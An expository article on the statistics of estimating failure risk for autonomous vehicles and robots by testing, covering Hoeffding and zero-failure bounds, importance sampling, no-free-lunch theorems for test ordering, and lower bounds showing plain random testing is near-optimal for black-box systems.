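# The limits of estimating a system's risk by testing, and how restricting the class of systems restores guarantees

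## Estimating a system's risk by running tests

To estimate the risk of a vehicle, robot or other autonomous system by testing, testers run it through many situations, record which runs fail, and infer how often it will fail in use. Regulators, manufacturers and independent laboratories use these estimates to compare systems and decide when one is fit for release. Some industries have numerical targets, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*).

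Failures that rare almost never turn up in a test of ordinary length, so engineers have worked hard to make tests faster. But a faster method can be accurate on every system its designers tried and badly wrong on the next one it is given. How much can a tester guarantee about a system that nobody has looked inside, and how much testing would that take?

### The testing model

Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, describe a test as a process that moves forward in steps:

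s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t); ω(t))

Here s is the state, meaning everything observable about the participants and their surroundings, such as positions, speeds and weather. The testing action u is whatever the tester controls, such as the behaviour of another car or a shove to a walking robot. The disturbance ω covers influences such as wind and road friction. The function f turns the present state into the next one. It includes the system under test, so it differs between makes of car and changes when a car's software is updated. A tester who sees only the inputs and outcomes, and assumes nothing else about f, is treating it as a black box.

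The example throughout is a driving case from *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016). An automated car is following its lane when a slower, human-driven car cuts in ahead of it. Three numbers define the start of the test: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap between the two cars, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated car then either brakes enough to avoid a collision or does not. The failure set C contains the states that count as failure, here every state in which the gap is zero.

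A scenario x is one complete test input, the starting state together with the sequence of actions or disturbances that follows. Write φ(x) = 1 if the run enters C and φ(x) = 0 if it does not. The nominal distribution p gives the probability of each scenario in the intended use. Zhao and colleagues fitted theirs to recordings from instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which had logged 403,581 lane changes, about 174,000 of them with the gap closing. The risk is the probability of failure when scenarios arrive as p prescribes:

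r* = E_p[φ(x)] = Σ p(x) φ(x)

With continuous variables, the sum becomes an integral. Risk in this sense depends on both f and p. The same car has a higher risk in a city where drivers cut in closer than they do in Ann Arbor. Any error in p therefore carries over into the estimated risk, as does any mismatch between a simulator and the road. He and colleagues warn that this mismatch can make simulation understate the risk. The mathematics below assumes that p is correct and the test is faithful.

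### Plain random testing

The obvious way to estimate r* is Monte Carlo estimation, which means drawing n scenarios independently from p, running them, counting the failures k and reporting r̂ = k/n. Each test fails independently with probability r*, so the estimate is unbiased (its expected value is r*) and has variance r*(1 − r*)/n.

How far off can a single exercise be? Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, answers for any n:

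P(|r̂ − r*| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error that the tester will tolerate, and solve for the number of tests:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2τ²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, τ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The formula gives 184.4, so 185 tests are enough. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this to only 265 tests, but reducing the error to at most 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445.

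This formula does not depend on the system f, the number of possible scenarios, or the number of variables that describe a scenario. A car that follows ten hand-written rules and a car that runs on a large neural network both need 185 tests, because the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome cannot exceed 1/4, whatever mechanism produces the outcome. The bound does require that the tester draws scenarios independently from p and that the system stays the same throughout testing. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) lists that stability among its assumptions.

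When the system is a safe one, the usual result is no failures at all, and then a sharper statement is possible. Suppose the true risk were ε or more. The chance of N passes in a row would be at most (1 − ε)^N. If N is large enough to push that chance down to β, a tester who has seen N passes and no failure can claim, with confidence 1 − β, that the risk is below ε. Solving for N gives the zero-failure rule:

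N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Weng and colleagues use the zero-failure rule to certify a region of starting states in which a robot almost always stays safe. At 95% confidence, the rule requires roughly 3/ε tests without a failure to show that the risk is below ε, or about 3 million tests for a risk below one in a million. Hoeffding's formula with τ set to one millionth would require 1.8 trillion. The zero-failure rule needs far fewer tests because it only bounds the risk from above, and because outcomes vary very little when failures are rare.

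However, even good systems have difficulty satisfying the rule. A system with a true risk of one in two million is twice as safe as the claim requires, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times safer than the claim requires. After a single failure, the tester needs a different formula and a longer run.

### Why rare failures call for relative error

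The 0.1 in the 185-test example is an absolute error in the estimated probability, so it is almost useless as a bound for rare failures. The simulation counts that Zhao and colleagues report imply that their model car crashed in roughly seven of every million closing cut-ins. An estimate of zero, made without running any tests, would be within 0.1 of the true probability, and even within 0.0001.

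The useful measure here is relative error, the error as a fraction of the risk itself. Let η be the relative error that the tester will accept and z the usual multiplier from the normal distribution (1.96 for 95% confidence). Plain random testing then needs

n ≥ (z²/η²) · (1 − r*)/r*

tests, and this number grows without limit as r* approaches zero. It is easier to think in failures than in tests. For a relative error of 20% at 95% confidence the tester must see (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, however long they take to arrive. For the cut-in crashes that means about 14 million simulated cut-ins.

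Unlike Hoeffding's formula, this one depends on r*, which is unknown. No number of tests fixed in advance can therefore guarantee 20% relative error for every system, because for any number of tests there is some system so safe that it will probably show no failures. The guarantee that holds for every f limits absolute error.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, which treats each mile of driving as one test. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would require driving until 96 deaths had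 occurred, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. In this case, estimating the rate takes 32 times as many miles as showing that it is below a given limit. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, identifies as a major challenge that the better a system performs, the harder it is to estimate its failure rate with confidence.

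Fleets have grown a great deal since that calculation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's lower figure. The zero-failure rule would support a claim about fatalities from those miles only if no fatal crash had occurred and a single f had driven all of them, with no software changes. The 8.8 billion miles is about thirty times the distance Waymo reports.

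Testing can estimate the rate of more common failures more precisely. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%, which leaves about three. Three crashes are enough to show that the fleet's rate is lower than the human rate, but far too few to measure it to within 20%.

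### Importance sampling

If failures are too rare under p, the tester can draw scenarios from some other distribution q in which dangerous ones are common, and correct for the distortion afterwards. In the cut-in example, q would favour short gaps and short times to collision. The correction is to multiply each outcome by p(x)/q(x), which is small for scenarios that q has made more frequent than they are in real traffic:

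r̂ = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

The estimate is still unbiased. When x is drawn from q, the expected value of φ(x)p(x)/q(x) is Σ q(x) · φ(x)p(x)/q(x), and the q's cancel to give Σ φ(x)p(x) = r*. This requires q to be positive wherever a failure can occur. A tester who doesn't know where failures can occur can make q positive wherever p is, which is the stricter condition in Llorente and Martino (2025), *Optimality in importance sampling*.

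The benefit depends on the variance, which for n tests is

(1/n) · [Σ φ(x) p(x)²/q(x) − (r*)²]

If a system has a risk of one in a million and q makes every failing scenario a thousand times more likely, about one in a thousand tests will fail, and each failure is given a weight of one thousandth. Estimating the risk to within a relative error of 20% at 95% confidence then takes about 96,000 tests, compared with 96 million for plain random testing.

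The best possible q is the distribution of scenarios given that they fail, q(x) = φ(x)p(x)/r*. Every test drawn from it ends in failure and has weight r*, so one test gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this q directly, because writing it down requires knowing the location of every failure and r* itself, which the tester is trying to estimate. It serves instead as a target for practical methods.

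Zhao and colleagues use a search called the cross-entropy method. They simulate a batch of cut-ins drawn from an adjustable distribution, change its parameters to make the scenarios that ended badly more likely, and repeat. With the resulting distribution, they needed 364 simulations to estimate the risk of a "conflict", in which the automated car enters a danger zone around the other vehicle, to within 20% at 80% confidence. Plain random testing needed about 5,900, roughly sixteen times as many. But the 364 excludes the search, which ran 100 simulations per round and supplied the parameters from its tenth round. Including those simulations, the reduction is about fourfold at best.

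The gain is much larger for crashes, which are rarer. The paper's reported speed-up of 2,000 to 20,000 times is a ratio of miles driven, and part of it comes from skipping the uneventful road between cut-ins. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* reports a smaller speed-up for a complete driving system on a simulated highway, where adaptive importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random testing.

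In the cut-in study, the search for conflicts shifted the distribution of gaps and left the times to collision almost unchanged. For crashes it did roughly the opposite, because the car's emergency brake responds to time to collision. So the right q depends on what counts as failure, and a car with a different braking rule could need a different q. If a system's failures lie where q makes scenarios a thousand times rarer than p does, the variance formula gives 96 billion tests instead of 96,000. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because a few very large overestimates balance the many runs that give an estimate of zero.

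### Efficient, reliable and repeatable

A testing method is efficient if it needs substantially fewer tests than plain random testing to reach the same accuracy. It is reliable if it achieves its claimed accuracy within a budget fixed in advance, for every system in a stated class. It is repeatable if running it again on the same system gives the same result with high probability.

An efficient method can still give a different result each time and take an unpredictable number of tests. Capito and colleagues re-implemented a published importance-sampling test for automated driving, ran it 100 times on one vehicle, and got 100 different risk estimates. The test stops when its running estimate of relative error falls below a threshold, so nobody knows in advance how many tests it will need. The longest run took nearly 90,000 tests for that vehicle, but only about 4,000 for other vehicles. A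 certifying body could hardly plan a programme around such a method, or defend the result to a manufacturer who asked for a second run.

Plain random testing, with its budget set by Hoeffding's formula, is reliable in the widest sense because the stated class can include all systems. Results vary a little between runs, but any two will usually agree to within 2τ. However, the method is inefficient, and Capito and colleagues, citing earlier work on robot testing, state that no method can be efficiently reliable for every f. *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (2022) presents what it calls the first impossibility theorem in the field.

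Running enough random tests gives a guarantee that holds for all systems. No method can give the same guarantee for all systems with substantially fewer tests, so a tester who wants to run fewer has to know or assume something about f.

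## Why no order of testing is faster for every system

Testers with a small budget usually begin with the scenarios that look most dangerous, such as the shortest gaps or the hardest shoves. Importance sampling builds the same preference into its distribution q, and adaptive methods revise it as results come in. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, argue that no such preference helps on average if the tester knows nothing about the system. Their theorem adapts a result from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, that all methods of searching for the lowest value of an unknown function perform equally well when averaged over every possible function.

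### Three scenarios and eight systems

Suppose a test programme has only three scenarios, an easy, a medium and a hard cut-in, and a car either passes or fails each one. There are 2³ = 8 possible systems, one for each combination of passes and failures. The tester regards all eight as equally likely and wants to find a failure as early as possible.

Whichever scenario the tester runs first, four of the eight systems fail it. Of the four that pass, two fail whichever scenario comes second. Of the two that pass both, one fails the third and the other never fails. The number of systems that first fail at each test is therefore the same in all six possible orders. Adaptive testing makes no difference, because every result before the first failure is a pass, so the tester has nothing to adapt to.

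Now suppose an engineer can guarantee that any car that fails a scenario also fails every harder one. Only four systems are then possible: one that passes everything, one that fails only the hard scenario, one that fails the medium and hard scenarios, and one that fails all three. The table counts systems by the test on which they first fail.

| First failure | All eight systems, any order | Four ordered systems, hardest first | Four ordered systems, easiest first |
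|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Test 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Test 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Starting with the hard scenario now exposes three of the four systems at the first test, while starting with the easy one exposes only one. If the car passes the hard scenario, the tester can also stop there, since the car must pass the other two. Of the four systems that the engineer ruled out, the hard scenario exposes one at the first test and the easy scenario exposes three. If the engineer's guarantee is wrong, the car may be one of these four, for which starting with the hard scenario is slower on average.

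### The theorem and its assumptions

Weng and colleagues describe a test by the same step-by-step function f as before. They assume that the sets of states, actions and disturbances are finite, and that the tester never repeats a run. The methods they compare cover the same scenarios and differ only in the order of the scenarios or the probability of picking each one. Because the system is a black box, Weng and colleagues also assume that every possible f is equally likely. They offer this as a formal version of the idea that "a robot can do anything".

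Let g be a particular list of results from the first m tests, and let A and B be two testing methods. The theorem is

Σ_f P(g | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(g | f, m, B)

where the sum runs over every possible f. The term P(g | f, m, A) is the probability that method A, applied to system f, produces exactly the results g in its first m tests. If A involves no randomness, each term is 0 or 1 and the sum simply counts the systems that produce g. The equation holds for every list g, so it also holds for anything a tester might compute from such a list, such as the number of tests before the first failure or the tenth.

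The proof proceeds one test at a time. Before any testing, each possible result occurs in the same number of systems for every scenario, so the choice of first scenario does not matter. After m tests, the systems that agree with the results so far still contain every combination of results on the untested scenarios, in equal numbers, so the next result has the same distribution whichever scenario is tested next. With N pass-or-fail scenarios, any given list of m results comes from exactly 2^(N−m) of the 2^N systems, under any method. Wolpert and Macready explain that, when summed over all functions, past performance has no bearing on future performance. They also extend the result to methods that choose their next test at random.

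The ban on repeated runs is needed because, as *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows in general, the theorem does not cover methods that revisit earlier inputs. Wolpert and Macready therefore count only distinct evaluations. This is reasonable for a simulator that always gives the same answer for the same input, since a tester can keep a record and skip duplicates. When a physical process has some randomness, however, repeating a test can give new information. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), a legged robot walking at 0.2 m/s fell in two of five trials under the same push. The impossibility paper argues that its result should extend to systems with random disturbances if one averages over all possible distributions of the disturbance, but it sketches this extension without proving it.

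As for finiteness, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems hold when the inputs are real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. Gaps and speeds are real numbers, but Weng and colleagues answer that digital instruments record them with limited precision, so the set of scenarios is finite, though very large. That is easy to accept, but it is much harder to accept that every f on such a fine grid is equally likely, since a car's response to a gap of 10.00 metres would then reveal nothing about its response to a gap of 10.01 metres.

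### Runs of several steps

The proof above assumes that each scenario's result can vary independently of the others. But a scenario in this model is a whole run, which passes through the same f several times, and the assumption of equal likelihood applies to f. Under that assumption, the outcomes of whole runs need not be uniformly distributed, as a small example shows, although Weng and colleagues state in an appendix that they are.

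Consider a system with three states, A, B and a crash, and two testing actions, u and v. Every run starts in A and ends after two steps, or earlier if it reaches the crash. For each combination of state and action, f always leads to the same next state, which is chosen once, with equal probability, from the three states.

If the tester applies u and then v, the first step ends in a crash with probability 1/3. Otherwise the system is in A or B, and applying v for the first time leads to a crash with probability 1/3. The total probability of a crash is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3) = 5/9.

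If the tester applies u twice, the first u again causes a crash with probability 1/3. With probability 1/3 it leads to B, where the second u causes a crash with probability 1/3. Otherwise the system stays in A, which shows that u leads from A back to A, so the second u cannot cause a crash. The total probability of a crash is 1/3 + (1/3)(1/3) = 4/9.

Four transitions matter here, each with three possible destinations, which makes 81 systems. The sequence u, v crashes 45 of them and the sequence u, u crashes 36. According to the theorem, the two counts should be equal, because a method that begins with one sequence covers the same scenarios as a method that begins with the other.

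A run also reveals part of what would happen in any other run that begins the same way. Of the 36 systems that survive u, v, the sequence v, u crashes 11, but u, u crashes only 6, because the tester already knows that the first u is safe. The gap between 5/9 and 4/9 shrinks quickly as the number of states grows, since a random system then rarely returns to a state it has just left, but the effect of shared beginnings remains. With a thousand states, one of them a crash, a two-step run is about half as likely to crash when the tester has already seen its first step succeed as when it begins with a different action. So even if every f is equally likely, a tester does better on average by avoiding runs that start alike.

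The equality becomes exact if we assume that every way of assigning results to scenarios is equally likely, instead of making an assumption about transitions. It is then Wolpert and Macready's theorem, with scenarios as the inputs and test results as the values. Single-step runs satisfy this assumption when every f is equally likely, there are no random disturbances, and the tester records the state reached as the result. If the tester records only whether the run crashed, the assignments are no longer equally likely. In the example above, a single step crashes with probability 1/3, so two different single-step scenarios both pass with probability 4/9 and both crash with probability 1/9. The equality still holds, because each scenario fails independently and with the same probability. Longer runs lack that independence, so the equality needs a separate assumption about their outcomes.

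### Closure under permutation

In the three-scenario example, testing methods stopped performing equally well when the engineer reduced eight systems to four, but this doesn't happen for every smaller class. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition for equal performance in 2001, and Igel and Toussaint build on it in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. A class is closed under permutation if, however the results of any system in it are shuffled among the scenarios, the result is a system in the class. When all systems in a class are equally likely, every testing method performs equally well on it if and only if the class is closed under permutation.

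The three systems that fail exactly one scenario form a closed class, because moving the failure to a different scenario gives another system in the class. Any order of testing finds the failure at test 1 in one of these systems, test 2 in another and test 3 in the last. The engineer's four ordered systems do not form a closed class. If a car fails only the hard scenario, moving that failure to the easy one gives a car that the guarantee excludes.

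Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, ran all 24 orders of testing four inputs on all 16 functions that assign each input a 0 or 1. The results on the full set agreed with the no free lunch theorem. When Sroka built new sets of functions by adding and subtracting the original ones, some orders did consistently better than others.

Every closed class is made up of blocks, each containing all the systems with a given number of failures. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of tests needed to find the first failure within a block. If n of the N scenarios fail, it is

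(N + 1)/(n + 1)

for every method that avoids repeats. With a million scenarios of which ten fail, that is about 91,000 tests.

So knowing exactly how many scenarios a system fails doesn't help a tester find them. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that even if someone knows how many of the untested inputs take each value, every arrangement of those values is still equally likely. A manufacturer's assurance that a car fails at most ten scenarios in a million leaves the class of possible systems closed under permutation, so it gives no reason to run one scenario before another. To choose a better order, the tester needs information about where the failures are.

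Igel and Toussaint showed that few classes are closed. Three pass-or-fail scenarios allow 255 non-empty classes of systems, of which 15 are closed. With eight scenarios, their formula gives 511 closed classes out of roughly 10⁷⁷. They find this encouraging because a class picked at random will almost certainly favour some methods over others. But people don't choose classes at random, and some of the most natural descriptions, such as "any system at all" or "any system with at most ten failures", give closed classes.

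Their other argument is more useful to a tester. Engineers usually have some idea of which scenarios are neighbours, and expect neighbours to give similar results. Suppose a test records the closest distance between the two cars instead of a pass or fail, and a small change in the cut-in can change that distance by at most one metre, although distances across all scenarios range from zero to thirty metres. Some shuffle of the results would put the zero next to the thirty, which breaks the one-metre limit. The class of systems that meet the limit is therefore not closed under shuffling. Even a fairly weak smoothness assumption thus makes it possible for one order of testing to be better than another.

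### Are real systems anything like random ones?

One objection to the theorem is that it averages over systems nobody would build. If every assignment of results to 1,000 pass-or-fail scenarios is equally likely, nearly all systems fail between 450 and 550 of them. No manufacturer would submit a car that failed about half its tests, so it doesn't matter if a testing method performs badly on one.

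Part of this objection is easy to answer. Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to populations in which some systems are more likely than others, and found that the equality holds exactly when any two systems with the same number of failures are equally likely. A population in which each scenario fails independently with a probability of one in a million meets that condition. Its members are very safe, yet all orders of testing still perform equally well on it. The theorem can therefore hold for safe systems, but it assumes that failures are as likely in one place as in another. An engineer will dispute that assumption, since a car is surely more likely to crash when another car cuts in close than when it cuts in far ahead.

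Weng and colleagues concede that true black boxes are still rare. They say the successes of importance sampling are not counterexamples to their theorem, because the systems in those studies were built for a specific function and so were not black boxes. In one study they discuss, a testing method forced a vehicle running the Apollo self-driving software into a collision in fewer runs than a rival method needed. In their view, choosing Apollo was enough to put the comparison outside the theorem. They expect the theorem's conditions to fit better as robots become more complex, and point to reports that high-risk scenarios learned from human drivers do not transfer well to automated vehicles.

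The argument from complexity is not very convincing, because a system can be hard to predict without its failures being equally likely everywhere. Wolpert and Macready have a better reply. They accept that any class of problems met in practice has some structure, but argue that this alone cannot justify a particular method. The person choosing the method has to know what the structure is and build it into the choice. Wolpert and Macready add that similar theorems hold when averaging over all possible probability distributions on functions, as well as over the functions themselves. A tester who says only that real cars are not random has therefore given no reason to start with short gaps. The reason has to be a specific claim about cars that is true of the car under test.

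Such claims can be wrong even when they sound like common sense. Weng and colleagues simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, as it tried to reach a steady walk of 0.4 m/s. Every two seconds the simulation pushed its torso for one second, with up to 40 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 20 newtons to either side. A run lasted at most ten seconds, and a fall counted as a failure. They tested two controllers. One was a recurrent neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was derived from a model of walking and tuned by an evolutionary search.

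The two controllers had different weaknesses. The neural network was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, above all when the robot was walking slowly or backwards. A search that began with those pushes would find the network's failures quickly, but it would be a poor way to test the other controller, which failed mostly in a different quarter of the range of forces. Starting with the hardest pushes was unreliable too. When the robot was slowing down at 0.2 m/s, with no push forwards or backwards, the neural network kept it upright against a sideways push of 20 newtons, but the robot fell at 10 newtons.

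The engineer's guarantee in the three-scenario example rules out this kind of reversal. The paper describes such reversals as rare among good controllers, but Cassie is not the only case. In the earlier legged-robot tests, a robot survived 100 trials with a 40-newton forward-or-backward push and a 25-newton push from its left, then fell in five of ten trials when the sideways push came from its right. Capito and colleagues, who tested Rabbit, a robot that moves in a single plane, also report no simple relation between push size and the risk of a fall.

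Two controllers with different weak spots are enough to prove that no single testing order is best for both. But we can infer little from them about averages over all conceivable controllers, and Weng and colleagues admit that an exact empirical proof of their theorem is hard to get.

Their vehicle study also supports the objection. They simulated two driving modules, one that could only brake to avoid a collision and one that could also change lanes, behind a lead car that behaved in one of five ways. The lead car could hold its speed, brake steadily to a stop, follow a cut-in routine based on established testing standards, predict the other car's path and block it, or follow a neural network trained to cause rear-end collisions. For the module that could change lanes, the collision rate over 1,000 runs was 3.9% when the lead car held its speed and 40.7% when it followed the trained network.

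The trained network was still not the harder test from every starting state. In one run, the lead car started in the next lane, ten metres ahead and travelling 15 m/s faster. Under the network's control, it cut in and braked too early, and the car behind stopped safely. Under the standards-based routine, it stayed in the side lane longer and caused a collision. Weng and colleagues mapped the starting states from which the lane-changing module almost always stayed safe. About 7% of starting states were safe against the network but not against the standards-based routine, and 31.5% were safe against the routine but not against the network.

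Some behaviours, however, were consistently harder than others. At the resolution used, every starting state that was unsafe against steady braking was also unsafe against the standard routine, for both modules. The theorem assumes there is no exploitable structure of this kind. According to the paper, the theorem is "not valid" for these vehicles, because a car cannot accelerate at will, cannot move freely sideways, and normally stays put once it has braked to a stop. The five behaviours also expose the car to different sets of actions, so the theorem would not cover a comparison between them in any case.

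For cars, the assumption that all systems are equally likely is false, and some ways of testing are better than others. But the Cassie results suggest that knowledge of which ways are better for one design may not carry over well to another.

### Equal averages are not a lower bound

The theorem compares testing methods with one another but sets no minimum on the number of tests, so it doesn't show that testing has to be slow. For example, if every assignment of results to a large set of pass-or-fail scenarios is equally likely, every method takes about two tests on average to find a failure.

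Two methods of testing with the same average can also have different worst cases. Take a million scenarios and the class of systems that fail exactly one of them. A tester who always works through the same list needs about 500,000 tests on average over the class, but needs the full million for the system whose failure comes last. A tester who shuffles the list before each exercise has the same average, but needs about 500,000 tests on average for every system in the class. Wolpert and Macready say that their theorems do not directly address such worst-case comparisons. They also construct two methods for a function with three inputs, where one method beats the other by a wide margin on one function and never loses by as much on any other.

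The theorem covers the results that a method turns up, but not how often each scenario occurs in real use, which also matters when estimating risk. Suppose the easy cut-in makes up 98% of traffic and the medium and hard ones 1% each. Across the eight systems, every order is equally quick to find a first failure. But a tester who runs the easy scenario first knows the risk r* to within a range of 0.02 after one test, whereas one who runs the hard scenario first still has a range of 0.99. So when scenarios have unequal nominal probabilities, some orders are better than others for estimating risk, even for a complete black box.

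The impossibility theorem is too weak to show that no method can be efficiently reliable for every system, though Capito and colleagues cite it as proof of this. The theorem concerns an average over systems, but a reliable method must achieve its promised accuracy on each system in the class. A proof would have to show that any method using substantially fewer tests than plain random testing misses that accuracy on at least one system. This requires a worst-case argument about failures in untested cases.

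## How a small hidden failure region defeats fast testing

We can find a minimum number of tests that applies to every method by working out how many tests it takes to tell apart two cars that behave identically except in a small set of scenarios.

### A safe car and a faulty car

We can divide all possible cut-ins into a million cells with equal nominal probability, each covering a narrow range of speeds, gaps and times to collision. The safe car passes in every cell, while the faulty car fails in only one, perhaps because a particular combination of speed and distance triggers a software bug. The faulty car's risk is therefore one in a million. The tester doesn't know which cell is faulty, and each is equally likely to be.

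Suppose the tester has n tests and may choose them by any method, including importance sampling and adaptive testing. If the method uses random numbers, fix them in advance. Applied to the safe car, the method then produces one particular sequence of n scenarios, which fall in at most n cells. Applied to the faulty car, it produces the same sequence until a test lands in the faulty cell, because every result before that is a pass. Let ε be the nominal probability of a cell, so that there are 1/ε cells. The chance that the sequence touches the faulty one is at most

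n / (1/ε) = nε

A tester who runs 100,000 tests has at least a 90% chance of getting the same results for both cars, and would then write the same report about both.

Now suppose the tester promises to judge every car correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester then approves the safe car with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the results for the two cars differ with probability at most nε, the tester approves the faulty car with probability at least 1 − δ − nε. But the promise allows a wrong approval with probability at most δ, so

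n ≥ (1 − 2δ)/ε

At 95% confidence, that is 900,000 tests for a risk of one in a million. The calculation averages over the position of the faulty cell, but it also applies to the worst case, because if the average probability of a wrong approval is above δ, the probability must be above δ for at least one position. Any method that uses fewer tests therefore fails to provide the required confidence for at least one car.

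Importance sampling can't avoid this problem. Under any distribution q, the cells' probabilities add up to 1, so making some cells more likely means making others less likely. A cell picked at random therefore has probability ε on average, the same as under p.

The zero-failure rule requires about 3 million tests for the same claim, so there seems to be room for a method three times as fast. However, most of that gap comes from the neat cells in the example. A tester who knew their boundaries could test 950,000 of them once each and stop. Suppose instead that each scenario fails independently with probability ε, that there are far more scenarios than tests, and that no scenario has more than a tiny share of the nominal probability. The risk is then very close to ε. Whichever n scenarios the tester picks, they all pass with probability (1 − ε)^n. Keeping the promise now requires (1 − δ)(1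 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln((1 − δ)/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

At 95% confidence, any method that works for all systems needs at least about 2.94/ε tests. The zero-failure rule needs about 3.00/ε, so no such method can reduce the number of tests by more than about 2%.

The bound applies when the nominal probability is spread over so many scenarios that no feasible number of tests covers much of it. That condition failed when the easy cut-in made up 98% of traffic, because a single test of it covered most of the probability.

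### Lower bounds for estimating the risk

Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved a lower bound on the number of tests needed to estimate a risk to within an absolute error of τ. They assumed that all scenarios are equally likely in use, and compared systems that fail in a fraction 1/2 + τ of scenarios with systems that fail in 1/2 − τ.

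Each of these groups is closed under permutation, so for a random member the choice of scenarios makes no difference, and only the number of failures helps to identify the group. In n tests, the expected numbers of failures in the two groups differ by 2τn, while chance variation within each group is about √n/2. The difference stands out only when n is at least of order 1/τ². The exact bound is

n ≥ (1/(4τ²)) · ln(1/(8e√π · δ))

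for τ up to 1/8, δ up to 1/6, and n up to a quarter of the square root of the number of scenarios.

The bound covers adaptive testing. It also holds for a method that answers "I don't know" almost every time, as long as its other answers are right with probability 1 − δ. Canetti and colleagues use this to extend the bound to methods that decide during testing when to stop. They cut such a method off at a fixed number of tests, count an unfinished run as "I don't know", and obtain a bound of the same order on the average number of tests.

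For an error of 0.1 at 99.9% confidence, the lower bound is 82 tests and Hoeffding's formula gives 381. The ratio between them approaches 2 as the required confidence approaches 100%. At 95% confidence the bound is too loose to be useful, but a direct calculation shows that any method needs about 65 tests to tell a risk of 40% from one of 60%, compared with 185 from Hoeffding's formula.

For relative error, Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, assume only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1. For pass-or-fail tests, the number required for a relative error of η is of order

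ln(1/δ) / (η² r*)

The tester can't fix the number of tests in advance, but can keep testing until the failure count reaches a threshold that depends only on η and δ.

Dagum and colleagues consider independent repetitions of one experiment, but if we again scatter the failures at random, their result also applies to a tester who chooses the scenarios. If every estimate must be within 20% of the truth, the tester must be able to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from one of 1.5 in a million. Any method needs roughly 54 million tests to do this at 95% confidence. Plain random testing needs 96 million to estimate a risk of 1 in a million that accurately.

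Plain random testing is therefore optimal over the class of all systems, up to a constant factor that is below 3 in these examples. This proves the claim by Capito and colleagues that no method can be efficiently reliable for every system.

### Importance sampling can fail without warning

Importance sampling can produce results that look excellent even when its risk estimate is far too low. This makes the error more harmful, because the tester may not notice it.

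Suppose a walking robot receives a sideways push x, measured so that positive values come from the right, and that the nominal distribution of x is a standard normal. The robot falls if x is above 4.5 or below −3. The tester knows about the weakness on the right but not about the one on the left, and so draws pushes from a normal distribution centred at 4.5, with the same spread as the original. Each fall then has the weight

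p(x)/q(x) = exp(10.125 − 4.5x)

Nearly all the risk comes from pushes below −3, which have a probability of 1.35 in a thousand, compared with 3.4 in a million for pushes above 4.5. But about half the pushes drawn from q are above 4.5, and essentially none are below −3. After 10,000 tests, the tester has seen about 5,000 falls. The tester reports a risk of about 3.4 in a million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.25 to 3.55 in a million, but the true risk is about 400 times higher.

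More testing only narrows the interval around the wrong number, because a push drawn from q is below −3 with a probability of about 3 in 100 trillion. If one such push did occur in a million tests, its weight would add at least 18,000 to the estimated probability, although a probability can't exceed 1.

A tester who stopped as soon as the apparent relative error dropped to 20% would stop after about 490 tests. Plain random testing, by contrast, has a 95% chance of producing a fall within about 2,200 tests, and nearly every such fall would come from the left.

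Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, analyse this kind of error in a system that fails when a standard normal input is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. In the robot example, γ is 4.5 and k is 2/3. They sample from a normal distribution centred at γ and prove that the true variance, divided by the square of the risk, grows exponentially in γ. Yet if the number of tests grows only as a power of γ, the estimate will very probably settle near the probability of exceeding γ alone, with a small apparent relative error.

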